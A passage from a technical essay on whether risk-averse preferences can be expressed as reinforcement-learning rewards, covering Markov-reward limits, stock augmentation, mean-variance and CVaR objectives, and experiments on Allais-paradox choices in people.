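Economists measure risk aversion at a given return $g$ by the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, $-u''(g)/u'(g)$. For the robot's owner it is $1/(2(g+1))$, which shrinks as the robot collects more cans. For an exponential utility $1 - e^{-\lambda g}$ it equals $\lambda$ at every return, so the next choice doesn't depend on the total so far. Exponential utility is therefore the only form of risk aversion about undiscounted returns that lets an agent choose without remembering that total.

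Could a designer avoid the memory by building the owner's caution into a cleverer Markov reward? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that this is impossible under the usual fixed discount. Take two Markov rewards with the same discount $\gamma \geq 0.5$, and let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be their returns. If

$$G_1(\xi) \leq G_1(\xi') \iff G_2(\xi) \leq G_2(\xi')$$

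for all infinite trajectories $\xi$ and $\xi'$, then there are numbers $a$ and $b > 0$ such that $G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$ on every trajectory. A change of origin and unit has no effect on how expected values rank lotteries. So two Markov rewards that put all trajectories in the same order also agree about every gamble between them, and neither is more cautious than the other. As corollaries, Skalse and Abate rule out a Markov reward whose return is the exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of another reward's return.

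The reason is that trajectories that tie under the first reward function must also tie under the second. Suppose three transitions have rewards of 0, 1 and 4 under the first reward function. When $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, the discount weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ can be divided into two groups in any proportion, much as binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. Some sequence of the 0 and 4 transitions therefore has the same return as repeating the 1 transition forever. For these two trajectories to tie under the second reward function, it must also place the middle transition a quarter of the way from the lowest to the highest. The same argument applies to any three transitions, so the second reward function can differ from the first only in its origin and unit.

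Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem requires a discount of at least 0.5, but it does require some lower limit. With a discount of 0.1, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 order trajectories like words in a dictionary, by the first step at which they differ, because all later steps together can offset at most a third of a point. Rewards of 0, 2 and 3 produce the same order, yet no change of origin and unit turns one return into the other. This exception matters little in practice because discounts are typically 0.9 or higher.

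The corollary about exponential utility is consistent with the earlier example, where a Markov reward existed for an owner who valued a return of $g$ at $1 - 2^{-g}$. The theorem assumes a single fixed discount, whereas the reward in that example gave each transition its own multiplier. If the return itself is discounted, representing even exponential utility requires tracking the time step, because the same gamble has smaller stakes the later it comes.

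The theorem also has an exception for certain environments, because it compares all conceivable trajectories and most of them may be impossible in any one environment. If the environment is a tree, so that only one route leads to each state and nothing more happens at the end of a branch, the second return can be any function of the first. Each state then determines the entire past, so the reward can depend on that past. Skalse and Abate see little use in this exception, since the designer would need a detailed map of the environment and the resulting reward would induce different behaviour in another one. But it does suggest the remedy, which is to include the relevant part of the past in the state.

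### Keeping a running record of reward

For a utility of the return, the relevant part of the past is a single number. In *stock augmentation*, which Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011, the agent carries this number, its stock $c$, alongside the ordinary state. The stock starts at a value $c_0$ that the designer chooses, and after each reward it becomes

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

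Without discounting, the stock is simply the starting value plus the total reward so far. With discounting, the division by $\gamma$ restates past rewards in the units of the present step. For example, with a discount of 0.9, a starting stock of 0 and rewards of 2 and then 1, the stock goes to 2.22 and then to 3.58. Discounting 3.58 back two steps gives 2.9, which is the discounted total $2 + 0.9 \times 1$. In general,

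$$c_0 + G = \gamma^t\,(c_t + G_t),$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. The stock and the future return fix the final total between them, so the agent can forget how it got there.

Without discounting, a utility $f$ of the total becomes a Markov reward, $f(c_{t+1}) - f(c_t)$, once the state includes the running total $c_t$. This is the change-in-utility reward of Bowling et al., except that the agent has to remember only the running total instead of the whole history.

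Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, worked out when this also succeeds with a discounted return. There has to be a number $\alpha$, which will serve as the discount on the new reward, such that for every $c$

$$f(\gamma c) = \alpha f(c) + (1-\alpha) f(0).$$

The new reward is then $\alpha f(c_{t+1}) - f(c_t) + (1-\alpha) f(0)$. The owner's utility meets the condition. If the stock starts at 1 and $f(c) = \sqrt{c}$, the final utility is $\sqrt{1+G}$. Since $\sqrt{\gamma c} = \sqrt{\gamma}\sqrt{c}$, the right $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{\gamma}$, and a discount of 0.81 on cans becomes a discount of 0.9 on the new reward. An exponential utility fails the condition because you can't tell from the stock how far discounting has gone. You can tell from the record Bäuerle and Rieder had used in 2014, which includes the current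 discount weight $\gamma^t$ along with the discounted total so far.

The utility need not be risk-averse, or even increasing. To make an agent collect exactly three apples, we can start its stock at −3, add 1 to the stock for each apple and use $f(c) = -|c|$. Each of the first three apples then earns 1, and every further apple earns −1. An agent that has learned to act well from every stock will collect two apples instead if it starts at −2, with no new reward function or further training. Ávila Pires and colleagues tested this idea on the video game Pong, where a single trained agent could reach various final scores on request.

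The planning method of Ávila Pires and colleagues tracks the full distribution of returns from each state and stock, and it can use measures of that distribution other than expected utility. It can optimize a measure only if the measure meets two conditions, which are also sufficient if runs have a maximum length. The first is *indifference to mixtures*: if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when chance picks the starting point. The second is that multiplying all returns by $\gamma$ must not reverse any comparison. Every expected utility meets the first condition, and the second always holds when $\gamma = 1$, so the method can optimize any expected utility of an undiscounted return in runs of limited length. Without the stock, such planning can optimize only linear and exponential utilities, as Marthe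 and colleagues showed in 2024. For endless discounted runs, the guarantee of Ávila Pires and colleagues also requires that the measure change at most in proportion to the change in the distribution. They prove that any measure that meets this requirement and is indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility.

Indifference to mixtures is slightly weaker than independence because it allows a strict preference to become a tie. For example, suppose a measure equals 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. A sure 0 ranks above a sure −1, but when each is mixed evenly with a sure −1, both mixtures score 0. This ranking violates independence, so no expected reward can express it, although the planning method can still optimize it in runs of limited length. An agent can also find the best policy by maximizing an expected reward of 1 for finishing at zero or above, since this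 maximizes its chance of doing so and achieves certainty wherever that is possible.

### Mean minus variance

Subtracting the variance from the mean is a popular way to express caution in finance, dating back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work. It looks like a mild correction to the expected return. We can test whether it satisfies independence by comparing a sure 1 with a fair coin that pays 0 or 4, then mixing each evenly with a sure 10 and comparing again.

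| Lottery | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin for 0 or 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Half sure 1, half sure 10 | 5.5 | 20.25 | −14.75 |
| Half coin, half sure 10 | 6 | 18 | −12 |

The sure 1 wins before the mixing and loses after it. If $V$ is the mean minus the variance and $\mu$ is the mean, the value of a mixture is

$$V(pA + (1-p)C) = p\,V(A) + (1-p)\,V(C) - p(1-p)(\mu_A - \mu_C)^2.$$

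Without the last term, $V$ would be an ordinary average and C would cancel out of every comparison. The last term depends on how far A's mean is from C's mean of 10, and the sure 1 is further from 10 than the coin's mean is.

The table also shows the coin with a value of −2, so this objective ranks it below a sure 0, even though the coin never pays less than 0. No expected utility that increases with money can produce this ranking.

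Exponential utility comes close to the same objective without either fault. The sure amount that is exactly as good as a lottery with return $G$ is its *certainty equivalent*, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that for exponential utility it is

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\lambda G}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[G] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G),$$

with a good match when $\lambda$ is small. Setting $\lambda = 2$ gives the variance the same weight as in the table. The certainty equivalents of the sure 1 and the coin are then 1 and 0.35, and after mixing they are 1.35 and 0.69, so the sure 1 stays ahead. The stakes here are much too large for the approximation, which is why the two objectives disagree.

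The left-hand side isn't an expected value either, because of the logarithm. But it always rises when the expected utility rises, so it ranks lotteries in the same order. So a formula that doesn't look like an average may still obey independence, and one has to test its ranking of lotteries to find out.

### Why a larger state is only a partial cure

Bowling and colleagues discuss an objective of this kind. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the best policy is to choose whichever action brings the total to 1. An agent that can't see the first reward can't follow this policy. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of temporal γ-indifference, their axiom about time, and propose using a larger state to fix it.

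They are right about the best policy. For example, if the penalty is three times the variance and the state records the first reward, the designer can give the agent a reward of 1 when the total is 1 and 0 otherwise, and the agent will behave as intended.

The ranking of the other policies is another matter. Consider an agent that always takes the 1 after receiving 0, and that takes a second 1 after receiving 1 with probability $q$. Its total is 2 with probability $p = q/2$ and is otherwise 1, so the objective comes to

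$$1 + p - 3p(1-p).$$

This value is 1 if the agent never takes the second 1, about 0.67 if it takes it two times out of three, and 0.75 if it always takes it. An expected reward is linear in $p$, however much of the past the reward depends on. It would therefore have to rank the agent that takes the second 1 two times out of three between the other two, but here that agent ranks below both.

So the objective violates independence as well as the axiom about time, even in the example's own environment. This matters because Bowling and colleagues' version of the reward hypothesis requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. It also matters once the agent leaves that environment. Given a choice between a sure total of 1 and a sure total of 2, an agent rewarded for a total of 1 takes the 1, though the mean minus any multiple of the variance is higher for the 2.

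### Conditional value-at-risk and the moving benchmark

CVaR averages the return over only the worst cases, which in this example are the worst half. A sure 2 has a CVaR of 2, and a fair coin flip for 0 or 10 has a CVaR of 0, so CVaR ranks the sure 2 higher. If each option is mixed evenly with a sure 100, the first mixture still has a CVaR of 2. In the second mixture, the 100 fills the better half, so the worse half contains both the 0 and the 10, and the CVaR is 5. Mixing both options with the same outcome has reversed their ranking, which violates independence. Ávila Pires and colleagues note the same violation using a sure 0 and a coin flip for −1 or 2, each mixed evenly with a sure 2.

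It may then seem odd that the same paper lists CVaR among the objectives its method can optimize. The explanation is a formula that splits CVaR into an expected utility and a choice of benchmark:

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(G) = \max_b \left\{\, b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - G,\, 0)\big] \right\},$$

where $\tau$ is the fraction of cases that count. For a fixed benchmark $b$, the expression in braces is the expected value of a concave utility: the agent loses $1/\tau$ for each unit by which the return falls short of $b$ and gains nothing by exceeding it. With $\tau = 1/2$, the four lotteries come out as follows.

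| Benchmark | Sure 2 | Coin for 0 or 10 | Half sure 2, half sure 100 | Half coin, half sure 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | −6 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Best for each lottery (CVaR) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

At a benchmark of 2, the sure 2 scores higher in both comparisons, and at a benchmark of 10, the coin does. Each row with a fixed benchmark obeys independence. CVaR violates independence because it scores each lottery at the benchmark that gives that lottery its highest score.

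Mean minus variance has the same structure. It is the maximum over $b$ of the expected value of $G - (G-b)^2$, and the best benchmark $b$ is the lottery's own mean, which changes when one mixes in another lottery. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat both as cases of the *optimized certainty equivalent*, the maximum over $b$ of $b + \mathbb{E}[u(G-b)]$ for some concave $u$. Exponential utility is also a case, but its maximum is the ordinary certainty equivalent, so independence still holds even though the benchmark moves.

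The formula also tells an agent how to plan. Bäuerle and Ott's approach is to set the starting stock to $-b$, so that the stock at the end of an undiscounted run is the return minus the benchmark, and to use the utility $f(c) = \min(c, 0)$, which counts only a shortfall. The steps are:

1. For each possible starting stock $c_0$, find the policy with the highest expected value of $f(c_0 + G)$. Planning on the enlarged state does this for all starting stocks at once.
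2. Divide that value by $\tau$ and subtract $c_0$.
3. Start the agent with the stock for which the result is highest, and let it follow the policy from there.

The highest result equals the highest CVaR that any policy can reach, including policies that use the full history. In practice, Ávila Pires and colleagues test a fine grid of starting stocks. They leave the width of the grid to the designer because it depends on the problem.

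With the starting stock fixed, the agent maximizes an ordinary expected reward, the change in $\min(c, 0)$ at each step. But the best starting stock depends on all the options in the environment. When the options are the sure 2 and the coin, the benchmark should be 2. If each is mixed with a sure 100, the agent picks the better option with a benchmark of 10 but not with a benchmark of 2. So each environment has a reward that leads to the policy with the best CVaR, but no single reward does so in both of these environments.

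### Limits on a second average

The earlier example of the can-collecting robot with a safety score showed that a limit on an average can reverse a preference. One can at a score of 0 ranked above 3 cans at a score of −1, but the order reversed when each option was mixed evenly with 0 cans at a score of 2.

No fixed weight on safety can replace the limit and give the right answer both before and after the mixing. If the reward is the number of cans plus $w$ times the safety score, then before the mixing the safe option scores 1 and the unsafe one $3 - w$, so $w$ must be above 2. After the mixing, the scores are $0.5 + w$ and $1.5 + 0.5w$, so $w$ must be below 2.

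Skalse and Abate prove that, within a single environment, if any Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as a rule for trading off several expected returns, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. They apply this to a version of the limit in which policies that fail to meet it are ranked by how close they come. No Markov reward can express that objective except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit or when the two rewards already rank policies in the same order.

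The same result applies to an agent that judges a policy by the lower of two expected returns, unless the same return is the lower one for every policy. This rule also violates independence. Suppose one option has expected returns of 1 and 1, and another has 2 and 0. The agent prefers the first because its lower return is 1 rather than 0. Mixing each option evenly with a third that has expected returns of 0 and 2 changes the first to 0.5 and 1.5 and the second to 1 and 1, so the agent now prefers the second.

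The designer can still set a penalty that makes the robot choose the best option in one environment at a time. When the robot has only the two unmixed options, a penalty of 3 makes it choose the one that meets the limit, and when it has only the two mixtures, a penalty of 1 makes it choose the one with more cans. As with the CVaR benchmark, the designer has to know which options the environment offers before setting the penalty.

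## What experiments show about Allais choices in people

The formulas for measures such as CVaR violate independence, but finding out whether people violate it takes experiments. With Allais's original prizes and odds, many people violate the axiom in the direction he expected. With other prizes and odds, they often obey it or violate it in the opposite direction. Some of the classic evidence may also come from people whose preferences obey the axiom but whose answers are inconsistent.

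### The first questions

Allais first put the choices to colleagues at a 1952 meeting on the economics of risk (Pawitan and Lee, 2021, *On rereading Savage*). The published version had prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs, with the same odds as the two button machines described earlier. Allais meant the questions as a thought experiment that readers could try on themselves.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked similar questions about smaller sums in 1979. They asked 72 people to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the sure amount. They then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% chose the chance of 2,500. Of the 95 people given the common ratio choices, 80% preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80%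 chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

All the prizes were imaginary. Kahneman and Tversky defended this by assuming that people often know how they would behave in a real choice and have no special reason to hide it.

### Weighting probabilities by rank

Kahneman and Tversky explained these choices by supposing that people weigh prizes by transformed probabilities. Their 1979 formula transformed each probability separately, so it could rank a gamble above another that was at least as good in every respect. John Quiggin's *rank-dependent utility* of 1982 avoids this by transforming the chance of getting a given prize or better. Tversky and Kahneman adopted the idea in 1992 in *cumulative prospect theory*.

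List the prizes from best, $x_1$, to worst, $x_n$, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The value of the lottery is

$$V = \sum_i \pi_i\, u(x_i), \qquad \pi_i = w(p_1 + \dots + p_i) - w(p_1 + \dots + p_{i-1}),$$

where $w$ rises from $w(0) = 0$ to $w(1) = 1$. If $w(p) = p$, this is expected utility. Cumulative prospect theory also measures prizes as gains and losses from a reference point, with a separate weighting function for losses and a utility that falls faster for losses than it rises for gains. When a gamble has no losses, it gives the same formula as rank-dependent utility.

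The weighting function of 1992 is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

and Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\gamma$ at 0.61 for gains. This gives $w(0.10) = 0.186$, $w(0.11) = 0.195$ and $w(0.99) = 0.912$. For the dollar version of the Allais choices, set $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1M) = 1$. The sure million is then worth 1, and the gamble is worth

$$w(0.10)\,u(5M) + [w(0.99) - w(0.10)]\,u(1M) = 0.186\,u(5M) + 0.725.$$

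In the first question, the sure million is better if $u(5M)$ is below about 1.47. In the second, the 10% chance of 5 million is better if $0.186\,u(5M)$ exceeds 0.195, so $u(5M)$ must be above about 1.05. Any value between these two limits produces the Allais pattern. Without the weighting, both limits are 1.1, so no value produces it.

The pattern arises because people give an extra 1% chance of winning far more weight when it makes the win certain. Raising the chance from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to the weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009.

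Whether the theory predicts the Allais pattern still depends on the utility of money. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated it as $x^{0.88}$, which makes 5 million worth about 4.1 times as much as 1 million. With that utility and those weights, the theory predicts that a person takes the riskier option in both questions. The exponent would have to be below about 0.24 to give the Allais pattern. But the 1992 estimates reproduce both of the 1979 patterns, where the two prizes are much closer together.

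### When the pattern appears, vanishes or reverses

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments on the common consequence pattern from 29 studies and concluded that the pattern is fragile. A preprint by Blavatskyy and colleagues, which includes two more experiments, lists the results individually, including three useful comparisons. Conlisk (1989) presented Allais's original odds to one group as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, and to another as gambles in three steps. Huck and Müller (2012) varied the prizes in a representative sample of the Dutch population and asked students the same questions. Baillon and colleagues (2016) used small real prizes and quite different odds.

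| Experiment | People | Obey independence | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, plain lists, imaginary millions | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, three steps, imaginary millions | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch sample, imaginary millions | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch sample, small real prizes | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
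| Huck and Müller, students, small real prizes | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues, small real prizes | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Conlisk's two versions have the same prizes and the same overall odds, so a person who cared only about those would answer both the same way. Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that presenting gambles as plain lists, rather than in stages or as frequencies, raises the share of Allais patterns by 13.5 percentage points. Using imaginary rather than real prizes raises it by about 10 points, although this estimate becomes uncertain after accounting for similarities between experiments from the same article. The pattern is also more common when the top prize is larger and when the middle prize is close to the top one.

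The effect of real money is hard to separate from the effect of large prizes because experiments don't pay participants millions. The largest real top prize in the data, from an experiment by Groes and colleagues (1999), was worth about 1,700 dollars at 2010 prices. Of the 99 people in that experiment, 23% showed the Allais pattern and 13% showed its reverse.

The reverse pattern depends on how the gamble divides up the probability. Allais's gamble takes 11 percentage points of probability from the sure million, the middle prize, and puts 10 on the top prize and 1 on nothing. The second question therefore compares an 11% chance of the middle prize with a 10% chance of the top prize. These chances look almost the same, so people tend to choose the larger prize. Baillon and colleagues moved 45 points, with 20 going to the top prize and 25 to nothing. Their second question compared a 45% chance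 of the middle prize with a 20% chance of the top prize, and many people who had gambled in the first question chose the safer option.

The word "fragile" therefore fits the direction of the violations better than their occurrence. In the experiment by Baillon and colleagues, 59% of people violated independence, more than in Conlisk's experiment. A reward function over the prizes can't express either the original pattern or the reverse one.

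The older data also need care. Kahneman and Tversky reported that 82% of their participants made one of the usual choices and 83% made the other, so at least 65% must have made both, but they reported 61%. When Blavatskyy and colleagues tried to reconstruct the individual answers, they got minus three people with the reverse pattern, which they attributed to rounding or a reporting error.

### How noise can imitate a common ratio effect

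Another possible explanation for the common ratio pattern, consistent with the axiom, is that people often give different answers when they face the same choice twice, even within a short time. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) explains how this can mislead an experimenter, a problem Graham Loomes pointed out in 2005.

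Suppose the safe option pays $x$ and the risky one pays $y$ with probability $p$. For the second choice, the experimenter multiplies both winning probabilities by $r$. With $u(0) = 0$, the safe option's advantage in expected utility is $d = u(x) - p\,u(y)$ in the first choice and $rd$ in the second. If random errors of the same typical size disturb both comparisons, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe in the first choice}) = F(d), \qquad \Pr(\text{safe in the second choice}) = F(rd),$$

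where $F$ is an increasing function with $F(0) = 1/2$. An error can overturn a small advantage more easily than a large one, so answers to the second question are closer to a coin toss. For example, take $r = 1/4$, as in the 1979 questions, and let $F$ be the logistic curve that many choice models use. Someone who takes the sure 3,000 80% of the time will then take the 25% chance of 3,000 only 59% of the time. This person has no common ratio preference, but a group of such people would show a drop of 21 points.

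This kind of noise can explain only a limited fall in the share of people choosing the safe option. A person who really prefers the safe option may choose it every time in the first question, but will still choose it at least half the time in the second. A person who really prefers the gamble chooses the safe option more often in the second question than in the first. So in any group of expected-utility maximizers who make such errors, the share choosing the safe option can fall by at most half. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment it fell from 80% to 35%, below the minimum of 40%, but with 95 people a gap of 5 points is within sampling error. In 143 common ratio experiments that Echenique and Tserenjigmid re-examined, the average share fell from 67% to 48%, well within the limit.

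The conclusion changes if the noise is in the person's utilities for money, which vary from moment to moment, and the person always calculates expected utility correctly. At each moment, multiplying both probabilities by $r$ doesn't change which option is better, so the share choosing the safe option should be the same in both questions. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider this the more faithful way to add randomness to expected utility. On that view, any reliable drop in the share between the two questions is evidence against the axiom.

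### Separating noise from preference

Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and three co-authors proposed a different design in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024). They asked people for amounts of money instead of comparing the shares of people who made each choice. In the first task, people state the sure amount that is exactly as good to them as $y$ with probability $p$. In the second, they state the amount that, if won with probability $r$, is exactly as good as $y$ with probability $rp$. Under expected utility the two amounts are equal. If people's errors average zero, they cancel out in the mean, even when they are larger in one task than in the other.

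An online experiment with 900 participants showed no systematic common ratio preference. The same participants also made ordinary paired choices, which showed how noise can produce the common ratio effect in people who don't have the preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that errors which average zero in utility don't average zero in money. For example, someone with square-root utility who makes no errors values an 80% chance of 30 dollars at 19.20 dollars. If an error adds or subtracts half a unit of utility with equal probability, the first valuation averages 19.45 dollars. If $r = 0.4$, the same error changes the utility of the second valuation by two and a half times as much, and that valuation averages 20.76 dollars. An experimenter would therefore report a common ratio preference that the person doesn't have.

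In this example the bias creates an effect, so it can't explain why the 2024 experiment found none. For the bias to hide a real effect, the errors in utility would have to be more than two and a half times as large in the first valuation as in the second. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with the right curvature and noise, an expected-utility maximizer can produce any pair of positive average valuations. A test that compares average valuations therefore needs independent evidence about the noise. Comparing how often each valuation is higher avoids the problem of curvature, but it can fail when the errors in the two tasks are correlated.

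Their alternative test, based on majorities, counts a common ratio effect only if at least half the choices favour the safe option in the first question and at least half favour the risky one in the second, with a strict majority in at least one. Under many models of noise, someone who prefers the safe option chooses it at least half the time in both questions. By this stricter test, 41% of the 143 designs show a common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 experiment, the rate is 10% for each.

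The majority test works well for one person who answers many times, but McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* that it can mislead when applied to a mixed group. Suppose that 60% of a group prefer the safe option and choose it nine times out of ten in the first question. The other 40% strongly prefer the gamble and choose the safe option once in a hundred. With $r = 1/4$ and logistic errors, these rates become 63% and 24% in the second question. The safe option's share falls from 54% to 48%, so the majority switches to the gamble even though everyone in the group maximizes expected utility.

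Allowing for more noise can also make a test miss real violations of independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments in which the choosers weighted probabilities as in prospect theory, so that independence was false by construction. A test that counts a result as a violation only if noise could not have produced it detected the violation 3 times, while the majority test detected it 9,727 times.

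### Beyond the classic odds

Both sides agree that the choice of prizes and odds affects the results. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who weights probabilities and found a common ratio reversal in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and odds. In the rest, one option was attractive enough to be chosen both times. Past experimenters mostly stayed close to the famous questions. McGranaghan and colleagues count 48 of 143 common ratio experiments that used exactly the 1979 odds, and 34 of 81 common consequence experiments that used exactly Allais's. In the experiments with Allais's odds, the Allais pattern was more common than its reverse by an average of 17 percentage points, but in the other common consequence experiments it was less common by 3 points.

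For their 2026 paper, McGranaghan and colleagues recruited 2,102 people online and covered 20 combinations of $p$ and $r$. One set of options in this design looks like this:

| Option | 35 dollars | 27 dollars | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| B′ | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| D | 9% | 0 | 91% |

Comparing A with B and then C with D tests for the common ratio pattern, and replacing B with B′ tests for the common consequence pattern. B′ is a mixture with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B, so under independence it can't be better than both.

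Each participant gave 20 valuations, naming the top prize that would make two options equally good, and then made 24 choices. One in five received a bonus that depended on one of their answers. Both Allais patterns appeared near the classic odds, with a high $p$ and a low $r$. The common ratio preference weakened as $r$ rose and disappeared at the two highest values of $r$. The common consequence preference depended on $p$ instead, and was slight when $p$ was high and strongly reversed when $p$ was low. This fits the result of Baillon and colleagues, whose odds correspond to a $p$ of about 0.44. Over much of the range, people also valued mixtures like B′ more than either of their parts.

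The valuations and the choices gave broadly the same results. This matters because the two methods are open to different objections, although the team had picked prizes for the choice tasks so that biases from noise would roughly cancel.

These results count against both expected utility and its best-known rival, prospect theory. With $\gamma$ between about 0.28 and 1, prospect theory's 1992 weighting function implies both Allais patterns at every combination of $p$ and $r$, so it can't produce the reversals. McGranaghan and colleagues suggest that people trade off the total chance of winning something against how good the winnings would be. They designed this model to fit their own data and acknowledge that it has limitations.

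People also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. The most common combination was a common ratio preference, a reversed common consequence preference and a liking for mixtures, but it accounted for only 15% of observations. The team repeated some of the questions and estimated that about half of the variation in valuations came from differences in preference and the rest from noise. A single weighting function for "human preferences" would misdescribe most of the people in this experiment.

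### Choices learned from experience

In all these experiments, people read the probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn them by trial and error, and people behave differently when they have to do the same. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) gave one group of students written descriptions of gambles. Another group saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to sample its payoffs before making one choice that counted.

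Two of their problems had the common ratio structure, with 3 and 4 points in place of 3,000 and 4,000.

| Choice | Chose the 4-point gamble after reading | Chose the 4-point gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or a sure 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4, or a 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |

People who read descriptions of the gambles showed the usual Allais pattern, while those who learned about them by sampling outcomes showed the reverse. People who learn from experience tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, whereas in prospect theory, people give rare events too much weight.

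Small samples explain much of the difference. The typical participant pressed each button seven or eight times, for a total of about 15 presses. In seven presses of the first gamble, a payoff of zero should turn up 1.4 times on average, but it has a 21% chance of never turning up and a 37% chance of turning up once. More than half of the samplers would therefore see it less often than expected, and the gamble would look better to them than it is.

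The reversal among samplers is therefore weak evidence against independence. A person can apply expected utility to the frequencies they have seen and still choose the gamble in the first problem and the safer option in the second. To test the axiom, an experimenter would have to compare each person's choices with the payoffs that person saw. A learning agent that estimates average reward from a few trials can make the same mistake about rare outcomes, even though the ranking it is meant to learn obeys independence.

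### Goals or mistakes?

Someone might make the usual choices, taking the sure million and then the 10% chance of 5 million, even when noise and small samples have been ruled out as explanations. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended expected utility as a guide to rational choice, made the same choices when he first saw Allais's questions. He then pictured the options as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

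| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, safe | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First question, risky | 0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second question, safe | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 |
| Second question, risky | 0 | $2,500,000 | 0 |

The last column (tickets 12 to 100) is the same for both options within each question, and the other two columns are the same in both questions. Savage decided that the last column shouldn't matter, switched to the safe option in the second question, and wrote that in doing so he had "corrected an error".

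Pawitan and Lee ask why Savage changed his second answer rather than his first, since the axiom requires only that the two agree. They argue that the first may be the better one to change, because the risky option would be preferable if ticket 1 paid nothing in the safe option, and one ticket in a hundred should hardly reverse a preference. Their argument relies on Savage's axiom about small events, which guarantees only that some sufficiently small event makes no difference, and a 1% chance need not be small enough. If half a million dollars would transform someone's life and a further 2 million would add little, one ticket in a hundred can reasonably lead them to choose the safer option in both questions.

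To write down the person's reward function, a designer needs to know which of the two choices was the mistake. If Savage's correction is right, the agent should play safe in both questions, but if the opposite correction is right, it should gamble in both.

Later experimenters tested whether other people would follow Savage. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) had people answer Allais's questions, showed them written arguments for and against the axiom, and let them answer again. Most of those who had violated the axiom did so again. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) gave participants an incentive to say which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed, participants could reconsider. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to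 fit.

The two results are compatible because participants committed to different things first. Slovic and Tversky's participants had already made particular choices and read a respectable argument for keeping them, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's had already endorsed a general rule. People may approve of a rule in the abstract without having thought about the cases where they would dislike its consequences, so a revision could mean either that they spotted an error or that they want to be consistent with what they said before.

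Other ways of recognizing mistakes don't settle the matter yet. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three of them in experiments on risky choice: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are in their choices, and checking whether the same pattern of behaviour appears in a related task where it is objectively a poor choice. The methods picked out different choices as open to improvement and led to conflicting conclusions about which attitudes to risk are legitimate.

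Bowling and colleagues distinguish a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, which is a good answer to much of this evidence. A reward function may well express the goal of someone who presses the wrong button, who never happens to see the rare zero, or who looks at Savage's tickets and wants to take back one of their answers.

But the answer assumes that the behaviour reflects a goal that satisfies the axioms. Someone who has studied the tickets, understood the argument and still prefers certainty when it is available may have no such goal. Their considered ranking of the lotteries is the best evidence about their goal, and it violates independence. Calling the ranking a mistake requires an argument that people who reject the axiom should still follow it, and the theorem about rewards is not such an argument.

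## Whether a fuller description of outcomes removes the violation

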